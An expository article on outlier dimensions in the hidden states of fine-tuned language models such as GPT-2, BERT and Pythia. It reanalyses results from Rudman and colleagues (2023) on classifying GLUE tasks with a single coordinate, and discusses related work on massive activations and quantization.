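# Outlier dimensions and task information in fine-tuned language models

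## Hidden dimensions, variance and fine-tuned classifiers

A transformer language model turns a text into lists of numbers. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to label movie-review sentences as positive or negative, using just one of the 768 numbers in the final list is almost as accurate as using all of them. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) reports 91.69% accuracy with that single number and 91.77% with all 768.

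### Hidden states, coordinates and directions

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 768 numbers per vector and 12 layers. Each layer computes an update for each token and adds it to the token's vector. One part of the update, attention, mixes in information from other tokens. The rest comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, and the running sum that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream.

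The additions happen entry by entry, so whatever a layer adds to entry 138 stays there unless a later layer cancels it. LayerNorm complicates this by bringing the whole vector to a standard spread, then multiplying each entry by its own learned factor and adding a learned offset. BERT, which Google published in 2018, applies LayerNorm to the running sum after every addition. GPT-2 applies it to a copy of the sum before each part of a layer, and to the sum itself only once, at the end.

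A *coordinate*, or dimension, is one numbered entry of the hidden-state vector. A *direction* is any weighted combination of entries, $w \cdot h$, where each entry $h_i$ is multiplied by a weight $w_i$ and the results are added. A coordinate is the special case with a single non-zero weight. There are 768 coordinates and infinitely many directions, and a hidden state can hold information along any of them. The GPT-2 result is odd because the class signal could have been spread thinly over hundreds of entries, yet a usable version of it was found in a single coordinate.

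### From a language model to a classifier

A classifier needs one vector for the whole text, the *sentence embedding*. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, put a special classification token in front of every input and take its final hidden state. That works because in BERT every token can draw on every other. In GPT-2 a token can draw only on the tokens to its left, so the first token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence and the sensible choice is the last one. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, describes a classifier of this kind. (Rudman and colleagues write only of "sentence embeddings" without naming the token; the last one is the likely reading for their GPT-2.)

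The *classification head* turns the embedding into one score per class. In its simplest form it is linear: $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, with a weight vector and an offset for each class. Some implementations insert one more small layer before it. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes the probability of class 1 is

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_0)}}, \qquad z_1 - z_0 = (w_1 - w_0)\cdot h + (b_1 - b_0).$$

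This formula depends on the embedding only through its component along $w_1 - w_0$, so a two-class linear head always compares a single number with a threshold. This does not explain why one raw coordinate can stand in for that direction, which training was free to choose.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log P(\text{correct class})$ averaged over the labelled examples. In *fine-tuning* as Devlin and colleagues practise it, training adjusts every weight in the model, starting from the pre-trained values. For a two-class task, the head adds 1,536 new weights to the smaller BERT's roughly 110 million pre-trained ones. Most of the adjusted weights therefore come before the head, so training can rearrange the embeddings as well as find a direction through them. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful sentence representation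 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning BERT must rearrange the embeddings to some extent.

Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models. BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa are encoders, in which each token can draw on the whole text. GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia (70, 160 and 410 million parameters) are decoders, in which each token can draw only on the text to its left. Six of the eight models have hidden states with 768 coordinates. The researchers trained each model for two to five passes over each task's training data and repeated every run with four random seeds. The models are small and all the tasks have two classes, which limits how far the results generalize.

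### Mean, variance and the five-times rule

Take a set of inputs, compute the sentence embedding of each, and look at one coordinate. Its mean $\mu_i$ is its average value over the inputs. Its variance $\sigma_i^2$ is the average squared distance from that mean. Rudman and colleagues count a coordinate as an *outlier dimension* when its variance is at least five times the average over all $d$ coordinates:

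$$\sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; 5 \cdot \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2 .$$

The outlier dimension with the highest variance in a given model is the *principal outlier dimension*.

The invented table below shows five coordinates out of 768, for two positive and two negative reviews. Suppose the average variance over all 768 is 1. (The rule would make no sense on the five alone: among five coordinates, one can reach five times the average only if the other four never vary.)

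| Coordinate | Review A (positive) | Review B (positive) | Review C (negative) | Review D (negative) | Mean | Variance | Outlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 10 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 10 | yes |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | no |

Coordinate 2 has by far the largest values but is useless for telling reviews apart, because it adds the same amount to a class score for every input, and the head's offset can cancel that amount exactly. A coordinate can separate inputs only if its value varies between them, however large its mean. In real models, the same coordinate often has both a large mean and a large variance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a coordinate in the last layer of XLNet, another pre-trained transformer, with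 a mean of 180, while the other coordinates averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Such a coordinate stands out in plots of average activation, but those plots show only its mean, not whether its value differs between a good review and a bad one.

Variance is necessary, then, but a lot of it is not enough. Coordinates 3 and 4 have the same variance, and a threshold at zero sorts all four reviews on coordinate 3 and only two of them on coordinate 4. The difference lies in where the variance comes from. If a share $p$ of the inputs belongs to class 1, and the class averages on a coordinate are $m_1$ and $m_0$, then

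$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)^2}_{\text{between-class}} + \underbrace{\text{average variance inside the classes}}_{\text{within-class}} .$$

On coordinate 3 the class averages are 3 and −3, so 9 of the 10 units of variance are between classes. On coordinate 4 both averages are zero, so all 10 units are within classes. The *class direction* is the direction in the full space along which the class averages differ.

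Coordinate 5 is coordinate 3 divided by ten. It sorts the reviews just as well but falls far short of the outlier threshold. A *one-coordinate classifier*, which compares one coordinate with a threshold, has the same accuracy at any scale, provided the threshold is scaled with the coordinate. An outlier dimension therefore doesn't have to predict a label, and a low-variance coordinate can still predict one. If high variance and good classification go together in real models, that is a result of training and doesn't follow from the definition.

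In an *isotropic* space, variance spreads evenly over all directions, whereas a space with outlier dimensions is *anisotropic*, meaning that its variance is concentrated in a few. A space can have equal variance on every coordinate and still not be isotropic, because two coordinates that always rise and fall together concentrate their variance along the diagonal between them. The literature also uses "anisotropy" for the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of randomly chosen tokens. A coordinate with a large constant value, such as coordinate 2, pushes that average towards 1 without concentrating any variance, so readers need to check which quantity a claim about "anisotropy" refers to.

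Models differ greatly in how concentrated their variance is. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and links such values to middle layers where one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance. In models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of directions to account for as much. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest single coordinate holds about 9% of the total variance on average, with a range of 1 to 17% across models. A coordinate in a 768-entry vector passes the five-times rule with only 0.65% of the total, so the term "outlier dimension" covers both coordinates that just pass this fairly low threshold and coordinates with far more variance than any other.

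### The five tasks

The classification tasks come from GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine English language-understanding tasks assembled from existing datasets. Rudman and colleagues used five of the two-class tasks and left out a sixth, on grammatical acceptability, because earlier work had found it very sensitive to training settings. GLUE's organisers keep the test labels private, so researchers usually report accuracy on the development sets. The dataset sizes and class shares below come from the thesis *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023).

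| Task | What the classifier decides | Examples in the evaluation set | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a movie review positive or negative? | 872 | 50.9% |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to this question? | 5,463 | 50.5% |
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? (news and Wikipedia) | 277 | 52.7% |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences from online news mean the same? | 408 | 68.4% |
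| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 40,430 | 63.2% |

The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer, which is "same meaning" on MRPC and "different meaning" on QQP. An accuracy of 70% is therefore a modest but real improvement over this baseline on SST-2 and almost no improvement on MRPC. Each pair in the small RTE set changes accuracy by 0.36 percentage points, so small differences there are mostly noise. On SST-2, the accuracy gap between GPT-2's full vector and its single coordinate, averaged over four runs, is smaller than the effect of classifying one more review sentence correctly.

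### The dispute before 2023

Researchers debated these coordinates for two years before anyone in this line of work tried to classify with one. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates with extreme LayerNorm factors and offsets in at least half of a model's layers. They found two in BERT, 308 and 381. Disabling both throughout a fine-tuned model sharply lowered its task scores, while disabling random pairs had almost no effect.

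Researchers often measure how close two words are in a model by the cosine similarity of their hidden states. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to five "rogue" coordinates dominate this measure in later layers. When they removed a single coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained under 5% of the variation in the old ones. Standardising every coordinate to mean zero and variance one brought the scores closer to human judgments of word similarity in nearly all layers. When they set the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the models' word predictions barely changed. In their account, the coordinates were mostly a measurement problem, tied to punctuation and position in the text.

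The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a coordinate in every layer at once, which damages all later computation. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate in one late layer at a time and measured word prediction in models that had not been fine-tuned. Kovaleva and colleagues also selected coordinates by their learned LayerNorm parameters, while Timkey and van Schijndel selected them by their contribution to cosine similarity. Neither group used the five-times variance rule, although Rudman and colleagues present that rule as following earlier work.

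The leading explanation for where these coordinates come from was word frequency. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that in BERT and RoBERTa the size of an outlier coordinate correlates with how common the encoded token was in the pre-training data. They then pre-trained a small BERT on text in which random rare tokens replaced many of the common ones, and no comparably damaging outlier developed. That model was also worse overall, so they do not make a clean causal claim. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, later found a related pattern in model outputs. In five of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, last-layer coordinates with extreme values on most inputs push predictions towards very common tokens such as "the". They selected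 coordinates by median activation, a criterion that a constant coordinate could meet, so these need not be outliers by variance.

Frequency may explain why a pre-trained model has such coordinates, but it doesn't obviously explain why one of them would track whether a reviewer liked a film. The older experiments mostly tested whether the information in a coordinate is *used*, meaning that changing the coordinate changes the model's answer. Rudman and colleagues tested whether the label is *decodable* from a coordinate in fine-tuned models, meaning that an outside rule can recover the label from the coordinate's value.

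## How fine-tuning changes the variance of single dimensions

Fine-tuning could leave a pre-trained model's outlier dimensions unchanged, enlarge them, add new ones or flatten them. Rudman and colleagues measured the effect and found that it depends heavily on the model.

They compared each pre-trained model with its own fine-tuned versions. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks, using four random seeds per task, which gave 20 versions per model and 160 in all. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.) After each run, they computed sentence embeddings for the task's validation examples and recorded which coordinates were outlier dimensions.

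They chose the training settings using only QNLI, evaluating each combination on a random 5% of the training data, and reused each model's best combination on the other four tasks. As a result, BERT trained for two passes at three times the learning rate of the other seven models, for example, while the Pythia models trained for four passes. Some of the differences between models may come from these different settings.

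### The largest variance before and after

The table below shows the variance of the principal outlier dimension, averaged over the runs, and the number of different coordinates that passed the five-times rule. The ratio is the fine-tuned variance divided by the pre-trained variance.

| Model | Top variance, pre-trained | Top variance, fine-tuned | Ratio | Outlier dimensions, pre-trained | Outlier dimensions, fine-tuned (all runs pooled) |
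|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 13.45 | about 670 | 4 | 64 |
| DistilBERT | 0.04 | 4.68 | about 120 | 3 | 25 |
| BERT | 0.10 | 4.87 | 49 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-2 | 619.18 | 3,511.82 | 5.7 | 6 | 8 |
| Pythia-70M | 13.49 | 61.54 | 4.6 | 2 | 4 |
| ALBERT | 3.74 | 9.30 | 2.5 | 3 | 60 |
| Pythia-410M | 12.15 | 6.48 | 0.53 | 11 | 129 |
| Pythia-160M | 32.71 | 9.85 | 0.30 | 35 | 27 |

The largest ratios are so high largely because the starting variances were tiny. RoBERTa's starting variance of 0.02 is rounded, so its true ratio could be anywhere from about 540 to 900. Before fine-tuning, the final vectors of RoBERTa, DistilBERT and BERT hardly differed between inputs on any dimension. ALBERT's largest variance started much higher, and after fine-tuning the largest variance in each of the four encoders was between 4.7 and 13.5. Variance is also in squared units, which makes the changes look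 larger than they are in the values themselves. For example, the standard deviation of GPT-2's top dimension was about 25 before fine-tuning and about 59 after it.

These figures don't include the average variance over all coordinates. If fine-tuning had multiplied the variance of every BERT coordinate by 49, the maximum would have risen just as much without any coordinate becoming more of an outlier. Each figure is also the maximum over all coordinates, so BERT's 0.10 and 4.87 may belong to different coordinates.

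GPT-2 is the clearest case of amplification. The same three dimensions had the highest variance before and after fine-tuning, and hardly any new outliers appeared. The variance of the existing outliers grew while their means shrank, so they shifted from a constant offset, which is useless for classification, towards values that differ between inputs. The researchers did not split the variance into between-class and within-class parts, so it is unclear whether these values vary with the labels.

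In BERT, most of the outliers are new. Only two coordinates passed the rule before fine-tuning, against 62 in the fine-tuned versions taken together. RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT changed in the same way. (For DistilBERT, Rudman and colleagues give 24 in their text and 25 in their table.)

The top variance fell in the two larger Pythia models, by about 70% in Pythia-160M and 47% in Pythia-410M. This contradicts the paper's general statement that fine-tuning increases both the number of outliers and the top variance. In Pythia-410M the number of outliers did rise, to 129, the highest of all eight models. This is possible because the threshold depends on the average variance, so when the top variance shrinks, the threshold falls and coordinates with moderate variance can pass it. Rudman and colleagues do not explain the decline. The Pythia design alone can't explain it, since the top variance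 of Pythia-70M rose. Numerical precision doesn't explain it either, since they trained the 70M and 160M models in full precision and the 410M model in mixed precision.

Growth in the top variance also does not reliably show whether the top coordinate predicts the label. The top coordinate predicts the label on several tasks in both Pythia models whose top variance shrank, but does so much less well in BERT and RoBERTa, where the growth was among the largest.

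The experiment has no control run on shuffled labels or plain text, so it does not show how much of the growth comes from learning a classification task. Extreme values can grow without any labels. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activation in four successive checkpoints of the language model Ling-mini, which went from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens of training to 10,240 after 20 trillion. The size of a single extreme value is not the same as variance over inputs, but this result is a reason not to attribute all the growth to the classification loss.

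### What the pooled counts mean

The fine-tuned counts pool all 20 versions of a model and include every coordinate that qualifies as an outlier in at least one run. Rudman and colleagues say these outliers "appear across all fine-tuning tasks and random seeds", but this cannot mean that each one appears in every run, because they report four for Pythia-70M, where no coordinate qualified in more than 70% of runs.

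Pooling can greatly inflate the totals. Suppose each fine-tuned BERT had five outliers, two shared by all runs and three unique to each run. The pooled count would be 2 + 3 × 20 = 62, the reported number, although no single model would have more than five. The real counts per run could be higher, but we can't tell from the published totals. Pooling can inflate the pre-trained count much less, because the researchers ran a single pre-trained BERT on five datasets. The reported increase from 2 to 62 therefore compares one model with 20 and overstates the change in any one of them.

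For GPT-2, pooling makes the result more impressive. The pooled count is eight distinct outlier coordinates, but it would be about 58 if just three outliers had appeared at random among the 768 coordinates in each of the 20 runs.

### Persistence across tasks and seeds

Rudman and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions present in pre-training remain outliers after fine-tuning, whatever the task or seed. The results for GPT-2 fit this conclusion well, and RoBERTa also has coordinates that qualified as outliers in every run, but the results for Pythia-160M fit it badly. Pythia-160M had 35 outliers before fine-tuning, and only 27 distinct coordinates qualified across all its fine-tuned versions, so at least eight of the original 35 never qualified after fine-tuning. No coordinate in this model qualified in more than 70% of runs.

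All 20 versions of a model start from the same pre-trained weights, so comparing the seeds tests whether randomness in fine-tuning moves the outliers. This comparison can't show whether a GPT-2 pre-trained again from scratch would have outliers on the same coordinates.

BERT and DistilBERT share their four most common outlier dimensions. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT and initialised with a subset of BERT's layers, so it started with the same numbering of dimensions. The outliers stayed in the same dimensions through both distillation and fine-tuning.

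### Positions in larger models

The largest model in these experiments has 410 million parameters. Much of the evidence on outlier positions in bigger models comes from engineers who want to store activations as 8-bit numbers. Such a format divides the range up to the largest value into evenly spaced steps. If one channel (a numbered entry of the vector that goes into a weight matrix) has values a hundred times larger than the rest, very few steps are left for the other channels. Engineers can shrink the large channels and enlarge the matching weights to compensate, but to do this efficiently during fine-tuning, they need to know in advance which channels will be large.

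Huang and Wu (2025), in *Quaff*, tested whether a list of outlier channels made before fine-tuning stays valid during training. They made the list by running 512 examples of instruction data through Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Then they fine-tuned the model and detected the outliers again as training went on. The list contained under 5% of all channels but covered more than 90% of the outliers, while a random list of that length would cover about 5%. The rate also stayed above 90% in LLaMA2-7B, and in Phi-3 when they kept the list from the instruction data but fine-tuned on graduate-level science questions.

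Huang and Wu divided the overall 5% very unevenly. They allowed 0.03% of the channels for the matrices that take the hidden state as input (the query, key and value matrices in attention, and the first matrix of the feed-forward network). That is about one channel in LLaMA2-7B, whose hidden state has 4,096 entries. They allowed 4% for the attention output matrix and 10% for the last feed-forward matrix. When they gave every layer the same share, the hit rate fell below 50% in the layers with the most changeable outliers.

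Only the matrices that take the hidden state as input have channels that correspond to its coordinates. The inputs to the other two are internal to attention and to the feed-forward network, and have their own channel numbering. The result closest to the GPT-2 finding of Rudman and colleagues therefore involves about one channel per matrix, but that channel was very stable, with a hit rate of 100% for these matrices in a test with contexts of 32,000 tokens.

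Huang and Wu also used methods such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Because the weights that produce the outliers were frozen, it is less surprising that the outliers stayed in the same positions here than in Rudman and colleagues' experiments, where training could change every weight. The sizes of the outliers did change. In the last feed-forward matrix of LLaMA2-7B, scaling factors fixed at the start soon stopped matching those computed from the current activations, and after 1,000 steps their correlation had dropped to −0.35.

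Chat models are another test, since their developers train them further to follow instructions. Two groups compared plots of base models and their chat or instruction-tuned versions by eye. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, count an activation as an outlier if it exceeds a thousand times the average absolute value. In LLaMA2 and Mistral models, they found the outliers in almost the same places, at almost the same sizes, before and after tuning. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had earlier reported the same for these model families, except that in Mixtral-8x7B the extreme values on the newline token disappeared after tuning.

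Chen and colleagues measured the sizes of the largest activations, but not their positions, in three Qwen2.5 models. Instruction tuning left the largest activation at 7,968 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised it from 13,248 to 13,312 in the 7-billion one, and lowered it from 30,848 to 22,144 in the 32-billion one. Activations changed mainly in the late layers and hardly at all in the middle ones. A classification head takes its input from the last layer, which is some distance from the middle layers, where the outliers are most stable.

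### Why stable outliers need not carry task information

The chat-model results don't support the claim that large models also keep task knowledge in their outlier dimensions. If a dimension came to store information about a new task, its values would have to change as the model learned the task, and the outlier dimensions in these chat models barely changed. In GPT-2, the same dimensions also remained outliers after fine-tuning, but their variance grew almost sixfold, so they could have stored new information.

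Sun and colleagues found that the extreme values in LLaMA2-13B occur only on the first token of a text, and they place GPT-2 in the same group. A decoder computes the values on the first token from that token alone, so these values cannot depend on whether a review is positive. If Rudman and colleagues took their sentence embeddings from the last token, the variance they measured is a different phenomenon from GPT-2's extreme first-token values.

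LLaMA2-7B also has extreme values on the first full stop or newline, and these can depend on the preceding text. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs these values to vary. Over 100 texts, the largest activation averaged about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while ordinary activations had standard deviations below 1. That variance would easily pass the five-times rule. Replacing the massive activations with their averages changed mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks only from 68.95% to 68.94%, while setting them to zero cut it to 36.75%. The model depends on these values being large, but their variation has no measurable benefit on those tasks.

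An and colleagues suggest that the large values serve to absorb surplus attention. Attention weights must add up to one, so a token must attend to something even when nothing in its context is useful. Tokens with extreme activations receive the surplus and contribute little to attention's output. The researchers trained five versions of GPT-2 with different attention formulas, and outliers formed in all but the two that could scale down this output according to context. Absorbing surplus attention is useful for almost any text, which would explain why instruction tuning leaves this function unchanged.

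These studies often identify different coordinates as outliers. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B under an older definition, which requires a coordinate to be large on many tokens and in many layers. None of the 10 coincided with the dimensions that hold the massive activations. Macocco and colleagues found that most last-layer outliers in their eight models are not outliers in earlier layers. Stable outlier positions in the middle of a network are therefore weak evidence about the vector passed to a classifier.

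Outliers can also be stable across very different inputs. *HiFA4* (2026) compares the 5% of channels with the largest values at the first layer of five models, using eight prompts that range from code to stories. On average, two prompts shared roughly 80 to 94% of these channels, depending on the model. Which channels are largest therefore depends little on the prompt, though their values could still vary in a useful way.

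Models can even learn a task without changing the weights behind the extreme values. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, found nine weights in the language model OLMo-1B that produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried. Removing such "super weights" made the model's text predictions collapse, but LoRA training that left them untouched raised accuracy on four-choice science questions from 61% to about 67%. Training only the weights they ranked as super weights lowered accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing, whereas training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices raised it to 64%. They used a single learning rate, and a lower one might make training the super weights less damaging, though this would not affect the LoRA result.

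## Classifying text with a single coordinate

Rudman and colleagues tested whether the outlier dimensions of fine-tuned models carry task information by trying to label each evaluation example from the principal outlier dimension, without the rest of the sentence embedding or the classification head.

### The threshold rule

Their procedure has four steps for each fine-tuned model:

1. Compute the sentence embeddings of 500 training examples. Use them to find the principal outlier dimension, $\rho$, and its mean, $\mu_\rho$.
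2. Give an input the label 1 if $x_\rho > \mu_\rho + \epsilon$, and the label 0 otherwise. Try every offset $\epsilon$ from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, and measure the accuracy of each on training data.
3. If a rule gets fewer than half of the training examples right, reverse the inequality.
4. Keep the offset and direction with the highest training accuracy, and apply that rule to the validation data.

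Step 3 is needed because fine-tuning can put class 1 on either the high side or the low side. The search covers 201 offsets and two directions, or 402 rules in total, so the risk of overfitting is small.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose coordinate 138 has the highest variance in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on movie reviews, with a mean of 10. Positive reviews cluster around 65 and negative ones around −45. Of the offsets searched, −4 gives the highest training accuracy, 98%, so the threshold is 10 − 4 = 6. A new review has a value of 48.3 on coordinate 138, which is above 6, so the rule labels it positive regardless of the other 767 values. If fine-tuning had instead put positive reviews around −45 and negative ones around 65, the same threshold would have classified 2% correctly, and reversing the inequality would have raised this to 98%.

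The rule uses only coordinate 138 of the final vector, but GPT-2 still runs all 12 layers to compute that value. The experiment therefore tests where in the final vector the label can be decoded, and a good score doesn't mean that classifying the text was simple.

### Accuracy with one coordinate

Each cell below gives the accuracy of the full model, then the accuracy of the principal outlier dimension alone, both in percent and averaged over four runs. The last column gives the average relative loss that Rudman and colleagues report, where a fall from 80% to 76% is a loss of 5%.

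| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.77 / 91.69 | 87.80 / 85.90 | 61.64 / 59.74 | 78.92 / 74.08 | 89.38 / 86.91 | 2.85% |
| ALBERT | 91.90 / 84.32 | 91.28 / 88.16 | 66.70 / 63.09 | 87.01 / 79.72 | 90.01 / 85.37 | 6.12% |
| Pythia-160M | 89.25 / 86.64 | 85.41 / 82.87 | 61.82 / 50.00 | 74.69 / 68.26 | 89.12 / 85.77 | 7.48% |
| Pythia-410M | 94.53 / 92.19 | 91.41 / 91.41 | 71.88 / 47.66 | 79.68 / 63.28 | 85.94 / 80.47 | 11.44% |
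| Pythia-70M | 87.30 / 72.62 | 80.14 / 62.93 | 55.14 / 53.97 | 70.71 / 68.75 | 86.88 / 70.93 | 12.58% |
| BERT | 91.86 / 77.58 | 90.11 / 69.69 | 61.01 / 55.60 | 84.80 / 76.04 | 90.13 / 68.27 | 16.33% |
| DistilBERT | 90.14 / 54.39 | 86.48 / 66.12 | 55.14 / 52.44 | 81.56 / 75.06 | 89.12 / 71.70 | 19.12% |
| RoBERTa | 94.35 / 63.85 | 92.78 / 59.69 | 76.56 / 70.31 | 86.15 / 80.70 | 90.99 / 81.53 | 19.23% |

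GPT-2 loses very little accuracy on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. BERT loses 20 points on QNLI and 22 on QQP, and DistilBERT drops almost to chance on SST-2. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the principal outlier dimension holds enough task information for classification in GPT-2, ALBERT, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but not in the other four models.

The averages support that split less well than they seem to, because they use two different formulas. For six models, the published figure is the mean of the five relative losses, apart from rounding and small inconsistencies. For RoBERTa and Pythia-410M, it is the relative loss of the mean accuracy. Using the first formula throughout changes RoBERTa's loss to 18.6%, which makes DistilBERT's loss the largest. It also raises Pythia-410M's loss to 12.6%, the same as Pythia-70M's, yet Pythia-410M is in the successful group and Pythia-70M is in the unsuccessful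 one. Pythia-410M differs in how uneven its losses are, ranging from none on QNLI to a third of its accuracy on RTE.

### Correcting for guessing

A relative loss in accuracy also gives credit for answers that need no information at all. On MRPC, a rule that always answers "same meaning" is right 68.38% of the time. GPT-2's fall from 78.92% to 74.08% looks mild as a 6% loss, but the full model had gained only 10.54 points over guessing, and the single coordinate keeps 5.70 of them, or 54%. The general formula is

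$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{one-coordinate accuracy} - \text{majority share}}{\text{full accuracy} - \text{majority share}} .$$

Applying it to all the results, with the majority shares of the standard evaluation sets, gives the following table.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 95% | 79% | 54% | 91% |
| ALBERT | 82% | 92% | 74% | 61% | 83% |
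| Pythia-160M | 93% | 93% | none | none | 87% |
| Pythia-410M | 95% | 100% | none | none | 76% |
| Pythia-70M | 60% | 42% | 52% | 16% | 33% |
| BERT | 65% | 48% | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| DistilBERT | 9% | 43% | none | 51% | 33% |
| RoBERTa | 30% | 22% | 74% | 69% | 66% |

GPT-2 still has the highest average, 84%, and its result on SST-2 is still striking. But for the two larger Pythia models, one coordinate now appears to work on three tasks and does no better than guessing on the other two. RoBERTa's top coordinate counts as a failure overall, yet it keeps a larger share on MRPC than GPT-2's does. Whether the top coordinate predicts the label seems to depend on the combination of model and task, and splitting the models into two groups hides this.

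The RTE column deserves little weight because the full DistilBERT and Pythia-70M models beat guessing on that task by only 2.4 points, or about seven of 277 sentence pairs. Even with all their coordinates, these models have almost no task information for a single coordinate to capture.

Randomness in training is also a problem on the small tasks. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger version of BERT hundreds of times per task, changing only the random seeds. The standard deviation between runs was about 7 points on RTE and 6 on MRPC (where their score mixes accuracy with another measure), compared with 0.3 on SST-2. Some runs on the small tasks failed and ended up near the majority share. If Rudman and colleagues' models varied as much, an average over four runs would be uncertain by about 3 points on RTE and MRPC. Comparing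 a model with its own coordinate in the same run cancels some of this variation, but comparing different models does not. The published averages include no measure of spread.

### Searching every coordinate

Rudman and colleagues then applied the same rule to every coordinate. The models that had failed did much better with a different coordinate. BERT's principal outlier dimension reaches only 69.69% on QNLI, but the outlier with the fifth-highest variance reaches about 89.7%, within half a percent of the full model. RoBERTa's best coordinate on the same task is about 1% below the full model.

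The table below gives the average relative loss with the best coordinate and that coordinate's percentile when all the model's coordinates are ranked by variance. A coordinate at the 99th percentile has a higher variance than 99% of the coordinates.

| Model | Average loss, best coordinate | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.43% | 96 | 94 | 95 | 93 | 90 |
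| BERT | 1.50% | 96 | 99 | 88 | 98 | 93 |
| ALBERT | 1.90% | 99 | 99 | 98 | 92 | 94 |
| GPT-2 | 2.48% | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.9% | 88 | 92 | 70 | 87 | 98 |
| DistilBERT | 4.44% | 99 | 98 | 31 | 95 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 5.20% | 96 | 99 | 19 | 96 | 70 |
| Pythia-70M | 10.27% | 64 | 56 | 38 | 13 | 66 |

RoBERTa moves from last place to first, helped by an apparent improvement on RTE. Without that task, its average loss would be about 1.6%. So in seven of the eight models, some single coordinate predicts the label nearly as well as the full vector on most tasks. GPT-2 differs from BERT and RoBERTa mainly in that its highest-variance coordinate is one of those that predict the label well. This is a smaller difference than if only some of the models stored the label in a single dimension.

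Rudman and colleagues describe the correlation between a coordinate's variance and its accuracy as strong for nearly every model and task. Some correlation is expected because the gap between the class averages contributes to the variance. The exceptions are mostly cases where single coordinates do little better than guessing. On RTE, the correlation is mild for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa and weaker still for DistilBERT and the Pythia models. On MRPC, there is no correlation in the two smaller Pythia models, whose single coordinates barely beat guessing. When no coordinate classifies well, the best one is nearly a random pick, which would account for percentiles such as 13, 19 and 31.

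A coordinate with a high variance percentile isn't always an outlier dimension. About 30 of the 768 coordinates have higher variance than one at the 96th percentile. RoBERTa's best coordinate on QQP is at the 90th percentile, so roughly 77 have higher variance. Only 64 different coordinates ever passed the five-times rule across that model's 20 fine-tuned versions, so in at least one run the best coordinate wasn't an outlier dimension.

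### The offset grid

The search uses the same 201 offsets for every coordinate, whatever its scale. GPT-2's top coordinate has a standard deviation of about 59, so all 201 thresholds fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and the search can place the cut very precisely. BERT's top coordinate has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so only nine thresholds fall within that range. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1, the only threshold in that range is the mean. The next closest thresholds are five standard deviations away, where nearly all inputs fall on the same side.

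This could make low-variance coordinates look worse than they are, which would strengthen the correlation between variance and accuracy. The size of the effect depends on class balance. In a balanced task, the mean lies halfway between the two class averages, which is usually a good threshold, so a coordinate restricted to its mean loses little accuracy. In an unbalanced task, the mean shifts towards the larger class. Suppose both classes follow a bell curve on a coordinate, with averages three within-class standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies 93% of examples correctly, but with MRPC's class shares, a threshold at the mean classifies only 88% correctly. Two coordinates that separate the classes equally well could therefore differ in accuracy by five percentage points just because one has larger values.

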